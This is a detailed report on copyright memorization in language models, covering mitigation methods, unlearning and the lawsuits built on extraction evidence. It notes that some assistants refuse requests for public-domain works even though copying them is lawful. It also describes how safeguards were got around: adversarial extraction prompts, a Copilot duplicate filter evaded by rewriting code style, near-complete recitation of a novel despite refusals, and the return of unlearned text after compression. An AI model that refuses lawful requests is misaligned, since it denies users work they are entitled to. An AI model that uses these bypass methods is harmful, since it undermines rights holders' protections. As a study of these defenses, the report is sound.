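Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, keep the text in the training data but don't train the model to predict every token in it. Their "goldfish loss" skips some tokens, for example one in four, though the model still uses them as context for later ones. When the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original.

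The gaps have to be the same in every copy of a passage. If the software skipped tokens at random, a model that saw 100 copies would eventually learn the whole passage. So the software computes a number from the 13 tokens before each position and skips the position if the number falls below a cutoff. A news article then has the same gaps on every site that reprints it.

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a passage of 256 tokens. If a model gives each true token a probability of 0.999, it recites the whole passage 77 percent of the time. Now suppose training skipped a third of the tokens, and the model guesses each of those correctly with a probability of 0.95. The chance of a perfect recitation is

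0.999^171 × 0.95^85 ≈ 0.01.

For a 16-token passage, the chance falls only from 98 to 75 percent, so the method protects long passages, such as a chapter, far better than short ones, such as a line of verse.

In the harshest test, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times over. It memorized 84 of them with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss. Beam search, which later recovered a whole Harry Potter novel from another Llama model, also usually failed to extract the articles from the goldfish model. But that model's output still shared about twice as many words, in the same order, with the articles as the output of a model not trained on them.

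Later work has tested larger models. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained 128 times on the same passages scored above 0.95 on ROUGE-L for most of them. With the goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4, although training skipped only 2 percent of tokens, and the model did as well on standard benchmarks. *Democratizing AI* (2025) extended the result to models of 70 and 405 billion parameters, but the larger model's copying rose slightly as training went on, probably because it had memorized the skipped tokens from Wikipedia before the experiment. The goldfish loss can't remove what a model has already memorized, so a developer has to use it from the start.

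The goldfish loss also makes a model learn less from each page, because it skips some of the tokens. Models trained with it lag a little behind standard models trained on the same amount of text, but catch up when given more. Skipping more tokens gives better protection but worse predictions, according to *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025). The Swiss open-weight model Apertus, released in September 2025, was trained with the goldfish loss. No large American developer is known to use it.

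### Training against word-for-word copying

Developers can also train a finished model to favor paraphrase over recitation. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) found 16,000 web passages that a model could continue almost exactly, and had a larger model paraphrase each one. (Tong Chen also led the CopyBench study.) They then trained the original model to rate each paraphrase above the passage it was based on. The training set included none of the test passages, so any improvement had to come from a general tendency to avoid recitation.

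The table compares this method with unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen texts. The first two columns show how often the model continued a passage closely. The third shows the share of its creative writing made up of 11-word sequences found in The Pile. The last shows how often it correctly gave the opening of a public-domain book or poem on request, which a user may want.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Book passages | Web passages | Creative writing | Public-domain quotations |
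|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 15.6% | 33.4% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| After unlearning the books | 0% | 28.3% | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| After ParaPO | 1.6% | 21.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |

ParaPO reduced copying everywhere, but the model almost lost the ability to quote works that anyone may copy. The share of math problems it solved also fell, from 58 percent to 53.5 percent. ParaPO worked well only with passages the model had memorized. With random passages, book copying fell only to 12.6 percent.

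To bring the quotations back, Chen and colleagues trained a chat model, Tulu 3 8B, to follow an instruction in its system prompt that allows or forbids copying. The model gave public-domain quotations 27.5 percent of the time when copying was allowed, about as often as before. When copying was forbidden, it continued 7.6 percent of web passages, down from 19.9 percent. But this method works only because the text is still in the weights, and anyone who can edit the system prompt can allow copying again.

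Tulu's ordinary chat training had already cut book copying from 16 percent to 1.2 percent, without any loss of public-domain quotations. That is a better trade-off than ParaPO's, but it may not last, because Liu and colleagues largely undid the same effect in a larger Llama model by fine-tuning it on novels.

### Does unlearned text come back?

Unlearning appeals to developers because it could remove one author's books from a model after a complaint, without retraining from scratch. The simplest method runs training in reverse, lowering the probability of each correct next token in the works to be forgotten. Most methods also keep training the model on other text so that it doesn't forget everything else.

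Unlearning can work very well on the works it targets, as the zero in the table shows, but it does little for other works. It can also remove facts, which copyright doesn't protect. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested four unlearning methods in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*. The models copied less but lost much of the factual knowledge in the targeted articles and books.

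A model can also stop reproducing a story word for word and still retell it. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) found that unlearning reduced exact matches to zero and made the output much less like the original stories in style and content, but some resemblance remained. According to the study, unlearning reduces risk but does not guarantee compliance.

Text that unlearning seems to have removed may return when someone compresses the model by storing its weights at lower precision, which people often do so that it runs on cheaper machines. Unlearning tends to make small changes to weights, and rounding can erase them. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. If the compressed model stores values only in steps of 0.1, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that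 compression to 4 bits per weight tends to bring back the forgotten material, while 8-bit models behave much like the uncompressed ones.

A little further training can have the same effect, even on unrelated material. *DurableUn* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models for 50 steps on 200 general instructions. The table shows how four of them scored on the material they were meant to forget, where zero means none of it came back.

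| Unlearning method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (training in reverse) | 0.028 | 0.436 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.222 |
| SCRUB | 0.037 | 0.113 |
| DurableUn | 0.040 | 0.000 |

The last row shows that recovery isn't inevitable. DurableUn's method accounts for compression during unlearning, and its effect also lasted through the fine-tuning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) likewise reports little recovery of news and book text after 4-bit compression. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) avoids the rounding problem by leaving the weights unchanged and altering the model's activations as it runs. That protects a service the developer controls, but someone who downloads the weights could presumably run them without the intervention.

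An unlearning method that passes one test may fail another. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that a method's resistance to retraining on the forgotten subject can differ greatly from its resistance to retraining on something else. *Leak@k* (2025) found that unlearned models still leak when they choose words at random, as chatbots generally do. A single test that always takes the most likely word can miss these leaks. No major developer is known to have unlearned a particular book from a commercial model.

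### Blocking copied runs of words

Methods that act while the model is writing leave the model itself unchanged. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced the most direct of these, MemFree decoding, to show its weakness. Before the model adds a token, the program checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens found in an index of protected text. If it would, the model has to use another token.

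The index is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether a string is in a collection without storing the strings themselves. It never misses a string in the collection, but it occasionally flags one that isn't. Ippolito and colleagues' filter for the 800-gigabyte Pile took up only 1.6 gigabytes because they included just the runs that occur more than once. Including every run would have taken about 40 gigabytes.

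The table shows four of the steps the method would take with the invented sentence "The old keeper lit the lamp and waited for the boat to return," using runs of five words instead of ten tokens.

| Last four words written | Model's first choice | Is the five-word run in the index? | Word used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old keeper lit | the | Yes | a |
| old keeper lit a | lamp | No | lamp |
| lamp and waited for | the | Yes | a |
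| and waited for a | boat | No | boat |

The output is "The old keeper lit a lamp and waited for a boat to return." The filter worked as designed, since no five words in a row match the original. But 11 of the 13 words are the same, and a reader would still call it a copy.

Ippolito and colleagues found that real models behave this way without being prompted to. When the filter blocked the exact text, the models produced it with misspellings, different punctuation or an occasional synonym. A looser measure of similarity identified up to twice as many memorized passages as an exact comparison. A shorter run length would catch more of these altered passages, but it would also block common phrases.

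Blocking the model's most likely next word can also make the answer worse. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) tested MemFree on models they had trained 50 times on the same stories and programs. The longest copied passages in the stories shrank from well over 1,000 characters to about 60. But the models solved about 32 percent of the problems in one hard programming set, down from about 43 percent, because changing a variable name can break a program. A plagiarism detector still rated the code as almost entirely copied.

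### Rewriting the flagged passages

BloomScrub, described in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), also uses a Bloom filter, but applies it after the model has finished its answer. It finds every stretch of at least 25 characters that matches the protected collection and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If any quotation is too long, it marks the quotations in the answer and has a second model reword them. It then checks again and repeats the process if necessary. If a long quotation remains after a set number of rounds, BloomScrub can replace the whole answer with a refusal.

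The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on tens of thousands of news articles and then asked it to continue them. About a fifth of its answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters, but after rewriting, at most 0.1 percent did. Quotations of more than 50 characters remained in 10.9 percent of answers for one set of articles and 5.6 percent for the other, and the optional refusal removed those too. The model answered questions about the articles' facts almost exactly as well as before.

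Some of the remaining quotations were harmless, such as the name of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which is 62 characters long and has no good paraphrase. A rewriting model can leave such a name unchanged, while MemFree would garble it. If refusal is switched on, the system withholds the entire answer because it contains the name.

The guarantee covers only exact quotations from works in the index, so a close retelling of a plot would pass. Most chatbots display text as they produce it, but here the user has to wait because the program can't check an answer until the model has written it.

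### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

A filter needs a list of protected works and a definition of similarity. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes a standard that needs no definition of similarity. It draws on the legal idea that copying requires access to the original. A model is "near access-free" if, for each protected work, its output always stays close to what a "safe" model trained without that work might have written.

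A number *k*, measured in bits, sets the permitted distance. In the strictest form, for every prompt and every possible output,

probability under the real model ≤ 2^*k* × probability under the safe model.

If the safe model would give each token in a 50-token passage a probability of one in 16, or 2^−4, it would produce the whole passage by accident with probability 2^−200. If *k* is 20, the protected model's chance is at most 2^−180, or less than one in 10^54. The safe model would produce a five-token phrase with probability 2^−20, so the same bound allows the protected model to produce it every time. That seems right, because copyright rarely protects a phrase that short.

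A weaker form of the standard limits the average distance instead of the largest one, so rare outputs can still exceed the limit.

Training a separate safe model for every book would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any given book, at least one model is safe because it was not trained on that book. They then combine the models so that any output must be reasonably likely under both, which keeps the combined model from reciting a book that only one of them memorized.

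Abad and colleagues' CP-Fuse is a practical version of this. At each token, it multiplies the two models' probabilities, each raised to an adjustable power, and gives less weight to whichever model has contributed more to the text so far. If one model begins to reproduce memorized text, the other soon gains more influence over the output. The longest copied passages in the stories fell from more than 1,100 characters to fewer than 30, with no loss of fluency. The combined model also solved about as many programming problems as the originals.

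The method requires running two models instead of one, and it depends on each protected work appearing in no more than one half of the training data. The researchers could arrange this easily because they had 6,000 separate examples to divide. A developer dividing the web would find passages of any famous novel in both halves. If both models have memorized a passage, both give it a high probability, so combining them does not steer the output away from it.

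### Objections to near access-freeness

Cohen (*Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, 2025) proves that a model can meet the standard and still let users copy its training data. The bound applies to one answer at a time, and a user can ask again. If each answer may reveal 20 bits, a text containing 2,000 bits of information could leak in 100 answers. Cohen also constructs a model that, after going through Vyas and colleagues' procedure, returns a protected work word for word when given only a description of its ideas. This is possible because the procedure doesn't fix *k* in advance. The distance can vary with the prompt, and for some prompts the bound is too loose to prevent copying.

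Both constructions are artificial. They show that the definition doesn't rule out copying, but not that CP-Fuse or a similar system would copy. Cohen acknowledges that the standard may still give useful protection in practice.

Vyas and colleagues had considered a related case, in which a user pastes a text into the prompt and asks for it back. The safe model will repeat the text, so the standard permits the real model to repeat it too. They consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor.

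The strongest legal objection, which Cohen credits to Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, is that the comparison has little to do with liability. Someone who copies a book can't defend himself by showing that he would otherwise have copied it elsewhere.

Cohen's own proposal protects users who behave carefully. It asks how likely a user would be to produce something close to a protected work with a model that had never seen that work, and calls this chance β. The real model must then keep the risk below a limit that depends on β. Cohen proves that differential privacy achieves this if no more than one item in the training data draws on any given protected work. Differential privacy is a way of training that adds random noise so that no single item has much influence on the model. The risk of copying is then at most about

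e^ε × β × *N*,

where *N* is the number of protected works in the data and ε measures how much influence one item can have.

With ε at 5 and 200,000 works, the multiplier is about 30 million. A person writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10 percent risk would need a β of about three in a billion. (Cohen's figure is one in a million, apparently because it leaves out the factor e^ε.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user might achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so even the toast is borderline. He calls the result mostly theoretical. Differential privacy also makes training more expensive and the resulting model worse, although Google has used it for VaultGemma.

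### A head-to-head comparison

In 2024 Wei and colleagues compared several of these methods and found that none did well on every measure. In the strongest recent comparison, *Anchored Decoding* (2026), He, Hayase and colleagues tested their own method against five others.

Anchored Decoding pairs a large model that may have memorized protected books with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method measures how much their predictions differ. If the large model assigns a very high probability to a word that is unlikely under the small one, it may well be reproducing memorized text. The method follows the large model while the difference stays within a budget and otherwise shifts toward the small one. Unspent budget carries over to later tokens. If the large model seems to have memorized the prompt, the answer starts with a debt against the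 budget, because copying tends to begin in the first few words.

The rival methods include R-CAD and TokenSwap. R-CAD looks up the protected passage most similar to the prompt and lowers the probability of the words that this passage makes more likely. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from a small model and those of all other words from the large one.

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the beginnings of passages from 16 copyrighted novels. They measured what percentage of the gap in copying between the large and the small model each method closed. The table shows the best quality each method reached while closing at least 75 percent of that gap. Accuracy is the share of statements in generated biographies that a web search supported.

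| Method | Accuracy | Fluency (out of 5) | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | never closed 75% | never closed 75% | 1.0× |
| MemFree | 37% | 3.2 | 1.0× |
| R-CAD | 37% | 3.4 | 2.0× |
| CP-Fuse | 20% | 3.2 | 1.3× |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.8 | 1.3× |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 | 1.1× |
| Small model alone | 9% | 3.0 | not given |

Anchored Decoding also came first with the other five pairs of models in the study. MemFree reached the 75 percent mark with only one of the six pairs, and a written instruction never did.

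The comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse because the study pairs a strong model with a weak one, while CP-Fuse was designed for two equally capable models with separate training data. The study also leaves out BloomScrub. Since the 75 percent is an average over six measures of copying, a method could reach it and still occasionally let a long passage through.

He and colleagues prove that their method satisfies a form of near access-freeness, but the proof may guarantee very little. The total budget grows with the length of the answer, and their settings gave budgets from 20 to 4,000 for 200 tokens. Even under the strict form of the standard, a budget of 200 bits would allow the 50-token passage above to appear every time, and their main version uses the weaker average form. At the looser settings, the support for the method comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

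Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, also use small models to steer a large one, but away from chosen works. They report better results than existing unlearning methods. They can also train the large model to imitate its steered output, so that it no longer needs the small models. No commercial assistant is known to use any of these steering methods.

### What commercial products use

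Refusal training is the most visible safeguard in commercial assistants, and its main drawback is over-refusal. Claude 3 Haiku often refused requests for public-domain books in the SHIELD tests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did the same in tests by Mueller and colleagues. Both models are long out of date, but Anthropic's September 2026 instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 are likely to cause the same mistake with old novels.

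Written instructions are easy to add, and companies have relied on them for years. Wei and colleagues quote Microsoft's 2023 instruction to Bing Chat not to violate the copyrights of books, news articles or song lyrics. In experiments, such instructions have done little to reduce copying. When Zhang and colleagues added one, the longest passage copied from one set of news articles stayed at 542 characters, while the longest from another set rose from 314 to 575.

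These tests probably understate what an instruction can do in a commercial assistant. He and colleagues used models without chat training, which are poor at following instructions, and Zhang and colleagues had trained theirs to recite. When Chen and colleagues tried an instruction on Tulu, an ordinary chat model, the share of web passages it copied fell from 19.9 to 16 percent. But its rate of correct public-domain quotation, which is lawful, fell from 28 to 17.3 percent, a relative drop about twice as large.

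Google's recitation check, which can cut off or empty a Gemini response, is the best-documented output filter on a general-purpose assistant. It makes extraction harder, but the continuation and fine-tuning experiments both still got a lot of protected text out of Gemini. The published tests don't show how long a match must be to trigger the filter or which works it covers. Gemini's RECAP scores suggest that it may also block public-domain books.

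GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, has an optional filter for duplicates. According to GitHub's 2023 description, which Wei and colleagues quote, the filter compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub and hides the suggestion if there is "a match, or a near match." In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues found that Copilot would reproduce a well-known function despite the filter if the prompt used a different style of code. GitHub may have tightened the check since then, as its description includes near matches. But Ippolito and colleagues had no access to the filter's workings, and GitHub's description doesn't specify how near a match has to be.

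Copilot's filter checks whether a suggestion matches public code, regardless of whether the user has the right to copy it. Much public code has a license that allows copying, often on the condition that the copy includes the license text. Programmers who turn the filter on may therefore lose suggestions they could lawfully use, including the standard license notice.

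## Does the law care how hard the text was to extract?

A copyright suit over an AI model can involve copies in up to three places: the developer's training data, the model's weights, and the assistant's output. Developers mostly defend the training copies as fair use, and judges look at the model's output partly to see whether it competes with the originals. When the output contains protected text, an unusual prompt may suggest that the user is responsible for it. Courts disagree about whether the difficulty of extraction matters for copies in the weights.

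### The Times's prompts and the "hacking" charge

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023. Exhibit J of its complaint contains 100 examples in which the newspaper gave GPT-4 the opening of a Times article, and the model reproduced, with few changes, long stretches of the text that followed. The complaint also includes ChatGPT conversations in which the user did not supply the opening. In one, the user complains of a paywall and asks for the first paragraph of "Snow Fall," a 2012 feature about an avalanche, and then for the next.

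In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss part of the Times's lawsuit and accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products. OpenAI said that producing the results took tens of thousands of attempts and relied on a bug. It also called the prompts "deceptive," according to The Verge's *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles*. The Times replied that the accusation was false and irrelevant, because it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

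"Hacking" is a poor description of Exhibit J, which prompted the model with the start of each article, much as the standard test for memorization does. The number of attempts matters for estimating how often a user would see such text, but much less for deciding whether the model had memorized the article, since an opening paragraph can't supply the exact wording of the next ten. OpenAI has a better argument about ordinary use, because few readers have the start of an article and need a chatbot to finish it, although non-subscribers often do see just the start of a paywalled article.

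The two sides were still arguing about the exhibit in March 2026. OpenAI asked the court for the prompts behind it and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees this case and related ones by other publishers and authors, has let claims about outputs go forward. Lemley and Cooper contrast two of his 2025 rulings, one for news publishers and one for authors, with a 2024 California decision. The California judge threw out the theory that everything a model writes infringes the books it was trained on. Plaintiffs therefore need to point to particular outputs that resemble particular works.

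### What the ChatGPT logs show

The New York cases have also produced the best evidence on how often ordinary users receive copied text. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had offered to find and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the judges refused, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. With the whole sample, the experts could calculate how often copied text appeared.

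The table gives the results as reported in two briefs that OpenAI filed on September 4, 2026, both titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*. The first is from the news cases and the second is from the authors' cases.

| Works | Expert hired by | Rate of reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Articles from all the news plaintiffs | OpenAI | 0.00012% (24 in 20 million conversations) |
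| The Times and the Daily News group | Publishers | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | Publishers | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Publishers | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept | Publishers | 0.000002% |
| 212 books | OpenAI | 0.00007% (14 in 20 million conversations) |
| Books | Authors | 0.00003% (31 in 108 million conversations) |

The copied passages were also short. The longest identified from news articles were 29 and 43 words. Twelve of the 14 book passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. Experts on both sides found very low rates of copying, so the models of that period evidently seldom reproduced these works word for word in everyday use.

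The rates are less informative about what happened when a user wanted an article, because most people use ChatGPT for other things, and those conversations lower the percentage. In a filing about the same logs, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about outputs. That leaves fewer than 2,000 related conversations. If all 24 reproductions came from those, the rate among them was above 1 percent. This rough figure is about 10,000 times the rate in the table.

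A low rate can also produce many copies when enough people use a model. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week. If each person had one conversation a week and the rate for news articles still held, about 1,200 conversations a week would contain copied passages. Newer models and filters may have changed the rate since 2024, and this estimate excludes close paraphrase.

The logs don't show clearly whether OpenAI's output filter reduced copying. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs from before it had a filter for books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These and the original 20 million probably make up the 108 million in the table's last row. If so, copying of books was no more common in the logs without the filter, but the two sides' experts may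 have counted differently.

### Does it count if only an expert could get it?

Both sides also tried to extract text deliberately. OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. He then aimed more than 9,400 adversarial prompts at 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3 percent of their content. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, along with non-public models and settings unavailable in the ChatGPT app. They extracted some text from fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and recovered on average less than 4.4 percent of each of those works. In the authors' cases, an expert used 5.3 million prompts, and the longest passage extracted was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*.

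These percentages make the results look smaller than they are. The Times alone claims about 6 million articles, and 2.6 percent of those would be about 157,000. The 1,899 words are only 0.62 percent of a very long novel, but many newspaper articles are shorter than that. Copying a small share of a work can still be infringement. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir.

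OpenAI relies heavily on a 2015 ruling about Google Books by the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Stein. Google had scanned millions of books and showed searchers short snippets. Researchers for the authors suing Google tried to collect as much text as possible and got at most 16 percent of a book, in scattered pieces. The court found fair use, partly because collecting the pieces took so much labor and produced such a poor substitute for the book. The ruling is good authority for the view that effort matters when a judge weighs harm to the market.

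The comparison with Google Books works better for some models than for others. Google permanently blocked parts of every page, so no search could retrieve a whole book. A chatbot's refusals are less reliable. Ahmed and colleagues got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to recite nearly all of a Harry Potter novel. This cost too much to be a substitute for buying the book, but once one person finds a method like this, it can become easy for everyone else to use, which was never true of Google's snippets.

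Even if OpenAI wins completely on training, some questions about output would remain open. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that a claim over any particular output would need a separate analysis. For now, the publishers are seeking judgment on outputs only against Microsoft. They say the issue isn't ready to be decided against OpenAI until the court rules on a request for sanctions, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

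In September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked Judge Stein to decide major issues without a trial. The day before, the United States (2026) had filed a statement supporting OpenAI's fair use defense and warning that misunderstanding the doctrine would hold back scientific progress. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the court granted OpenAI's motion in October over a study that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded without disclosing it, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. The page lists developments up to October 30, 2026 and includes no ruling on the September motions.

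### Simple prompts in Munich

In its case against OpenAI, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would supply the lyrics of well-known German songs when a user asked for them in plain words. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favor on November 11, 2025. It held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them, and that reproducing the lyrics in answers was a further infringement. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex to match by chance. It held OpenAI responsible rather than the users, because such simple requests had not determined what the model would write.

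Critics of the ruling think the court inferred too much from this evidence. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the court gave decisive weight to prompts that merely "looked simple" and relied on a selection of screenshots. Readers can't tell from a selection how often the lyrics appear, since GEMA had no reason to present failures. But one long, accurate recitation is good evidence that the model had memorized a song.

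The same court explained the role of the prompt more fully on July 31, 2026, when it ruled against Suno, a company whose model generates music. Conventus Law describes the judgment in detail, and Suno can still appeal it. GEMA had prompted the model with the lyrics, title and a style for each of six songs, repeating each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and the outputs resembled the original music. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the results by supplying the full lyrics.

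The court distinguished open-ended prompts from steering prompts, which push the model toward a particular result. Supplying a song's lyrics did not steer the model toward its melody. Lyrics affect where the stressed notes fall, but anyone can set the same words to a different tune, so the court reasoned that if the output had the original melody, the melody must have come from the model. Repeating a prompt was not steering either, because the input, the weights and the probabilities stayed the same each time.

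This resembles the way researchers subtract words that the prompt supplied. A researcher would also want a negative control. For example, GEMA could have entered the lyrics of songs released after Suno trained its model and checked whether 176 tries ever produced a melody close to the real one. The court instead compared the music itself and refused to appoint an expert, because Suno offered no alternative explanation for the similarity.

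The number of tries did affect one part of the judgment. German law gives copyright owners the right to decide whether a work is made available for the public to access whenever they choose. GEMA's claim under this right failed because a user who may need 176 attempts can't get the song whenever they like. GEMA succeeded under a broader right instead, because the court thought the service had so many users that the songs would still reach the public even if only one attempt in 176 worked.

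A jailbreak might lead to a different result. Conventus Law concludes that the court's reasoning on direct liability requires both memorization and output from open-ended prompts. If protected text appeared only after users steered the model toward it, a court would have to consider whether the company was responsible for their actions. If a jailbreak prompt contained only a novel's first sentence and the model produced the rest, the output could still prove memorization, because the prompt can't have supplied that text.

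### When no copied text reaches the court

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on the use of books to train language models, and both found fair use on the evidence before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. Judge William Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to stop such output, and he compared that software to Google's limits on snippets. He added that the case would have been different if users had received infringing output. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books it had downloaded.

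The judge accepted an undisputed description of Anthropic's safeguards, and neither side had tested how well they worked. A few months later, Ahmed and colleagues extracted their Harry Potter text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This casts doubt on whether the safeguards stopped all such text from reaching users, though it doesn't show that ordinary users received any.

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* raised the issue of copying in outputs, but even prompts designed to extract training text produced no more than about 50 words from any of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that Llama could not reproduce a meaningful amount of them. That was probably right for these plaintiffs, since Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost none of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. But the model had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, so the evidence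 would have looked very different if J. K. Rowling had sued.

The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States and considered the California rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. It rejected fair use because, unlike in those cases, the training material had reappeared in what users received. Its reading of fair use doesn't bind American judges, but it shows how much the California rulings depend on what the plaintiffs managed to extract.

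### Do good safeguards help the developer?

Under American law, safeguards can support a developer's argument that training was fair use, and they can make it harder to hold the developer liable for what its users do.

The US Copyright Office considered limits on what models can output in a May 2025 pre-publication report on AI training. One of the four fair use factors concerns how much of a work the defendant used. Training normally uses the whole work, which counts against the developer. The Office thought this factor might weigh less heavily if effective limits kept the model from reproducing the works. Its view is advisory, so judges may reject it. It also depends on the limits being effective, which is hard to establish from a company's own description.

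OpenAI says it began removing duplicates from its training data by 2019, with GPT-2, and started looking for near copies too with GPT-3. It says it avoids training on any excerpt a second time until it has used the whole dataset. It also says it trains finished models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and checks their output with a Bloom filter, a compact index of text sequences.

The index covers only part of the training data, the sequences that OpenAI's internal tests found its models were likely to reproduce. This is a sensible way to keep the index small, but the filter would also miss any passage that the tests missed. According to PPC Land, the publishers point to tools that outsiders built on OpenAI's platform under names such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall." A developer has a weaker claim to effective safeguards if it trains its model to refuse a request but hosts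 a tool advertised for the same purpose.

Anthropic's dispute with music publishers shows that safeguards can also become evidence against a developer. Concord, Universal and other publishers sued in 2023 because Claude was reproducing song lyrics. In January 2025 the court approved an agreement on part of the case, under which Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models, and the publishers could report failures for the company to investigate. The agreement did not settle whether training on the lyrics was lawful. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop using the lyrics for training while the case continued, because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm.

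She also dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users, because the publishers had not adequately alleged that users had infringed. The publishers' own test prompts could show what Claude was able to produce, but not that the public had asked for it. The publishers amended their complaint, and in October 2025 she let those claims proceed. She reasoned in part that a company would be unlikely to build guardrails against lyrics unless it knew that people were asking for them. The publishers filed another suit in January 2026, accusing Anthropic of downloading pirated copies of songbooks and lyrics.

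Knowledge of this kind became less important in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers shared music illegally. The court held that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or designed its service for it. Guardrails are evidence that a developer intended to prevent infringement, so they should now help it more than they hurt it on this point. The decision does not protect a developer if a court finds that the developer made the copy itself.

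The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to use "appropriate and proportionate" technical measures to keep their models from reproducing training material in an infringing way. Signatories must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn against them in the documentation. The commitment still applies when a developer supplies its model to another company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

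The code is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to have a policy on respecting copyright. That duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the rules don't yet fully apply to most of the models that researchers have tested for copying.

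Following the code does not excuse an infringement. The Munich court rejected that defense in the Suno case, quoting the code's statement that signing it "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright." The court also made no allowance for the difficulty of preventing memorization. European law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner opts out. The court accepted that this exception can cover AI training but held that it does not cover works the model memorizes. It added that developers who can't prevent memorization can't rely on the exception to train on protected works at all.

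Under this reasoning, an output filter can reduce infringing answers but leaves the copy in the weights. Methods that stop a model from memorizing a text, such as removing duplicates or skipping tokens during training, would help a developer in Munich much more.

### When the assistant reads the article online

A chatbot can use an article in an answer without having memorized it, by finding it on the web. The EU's highest court is considering such a case, brought against Google by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news sites. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), Like Company says Gemini reproduced its articles between June 2023 and May 2024, and the Hungarian court that referred the case asked about answers that were partly identical to the publisher's text.

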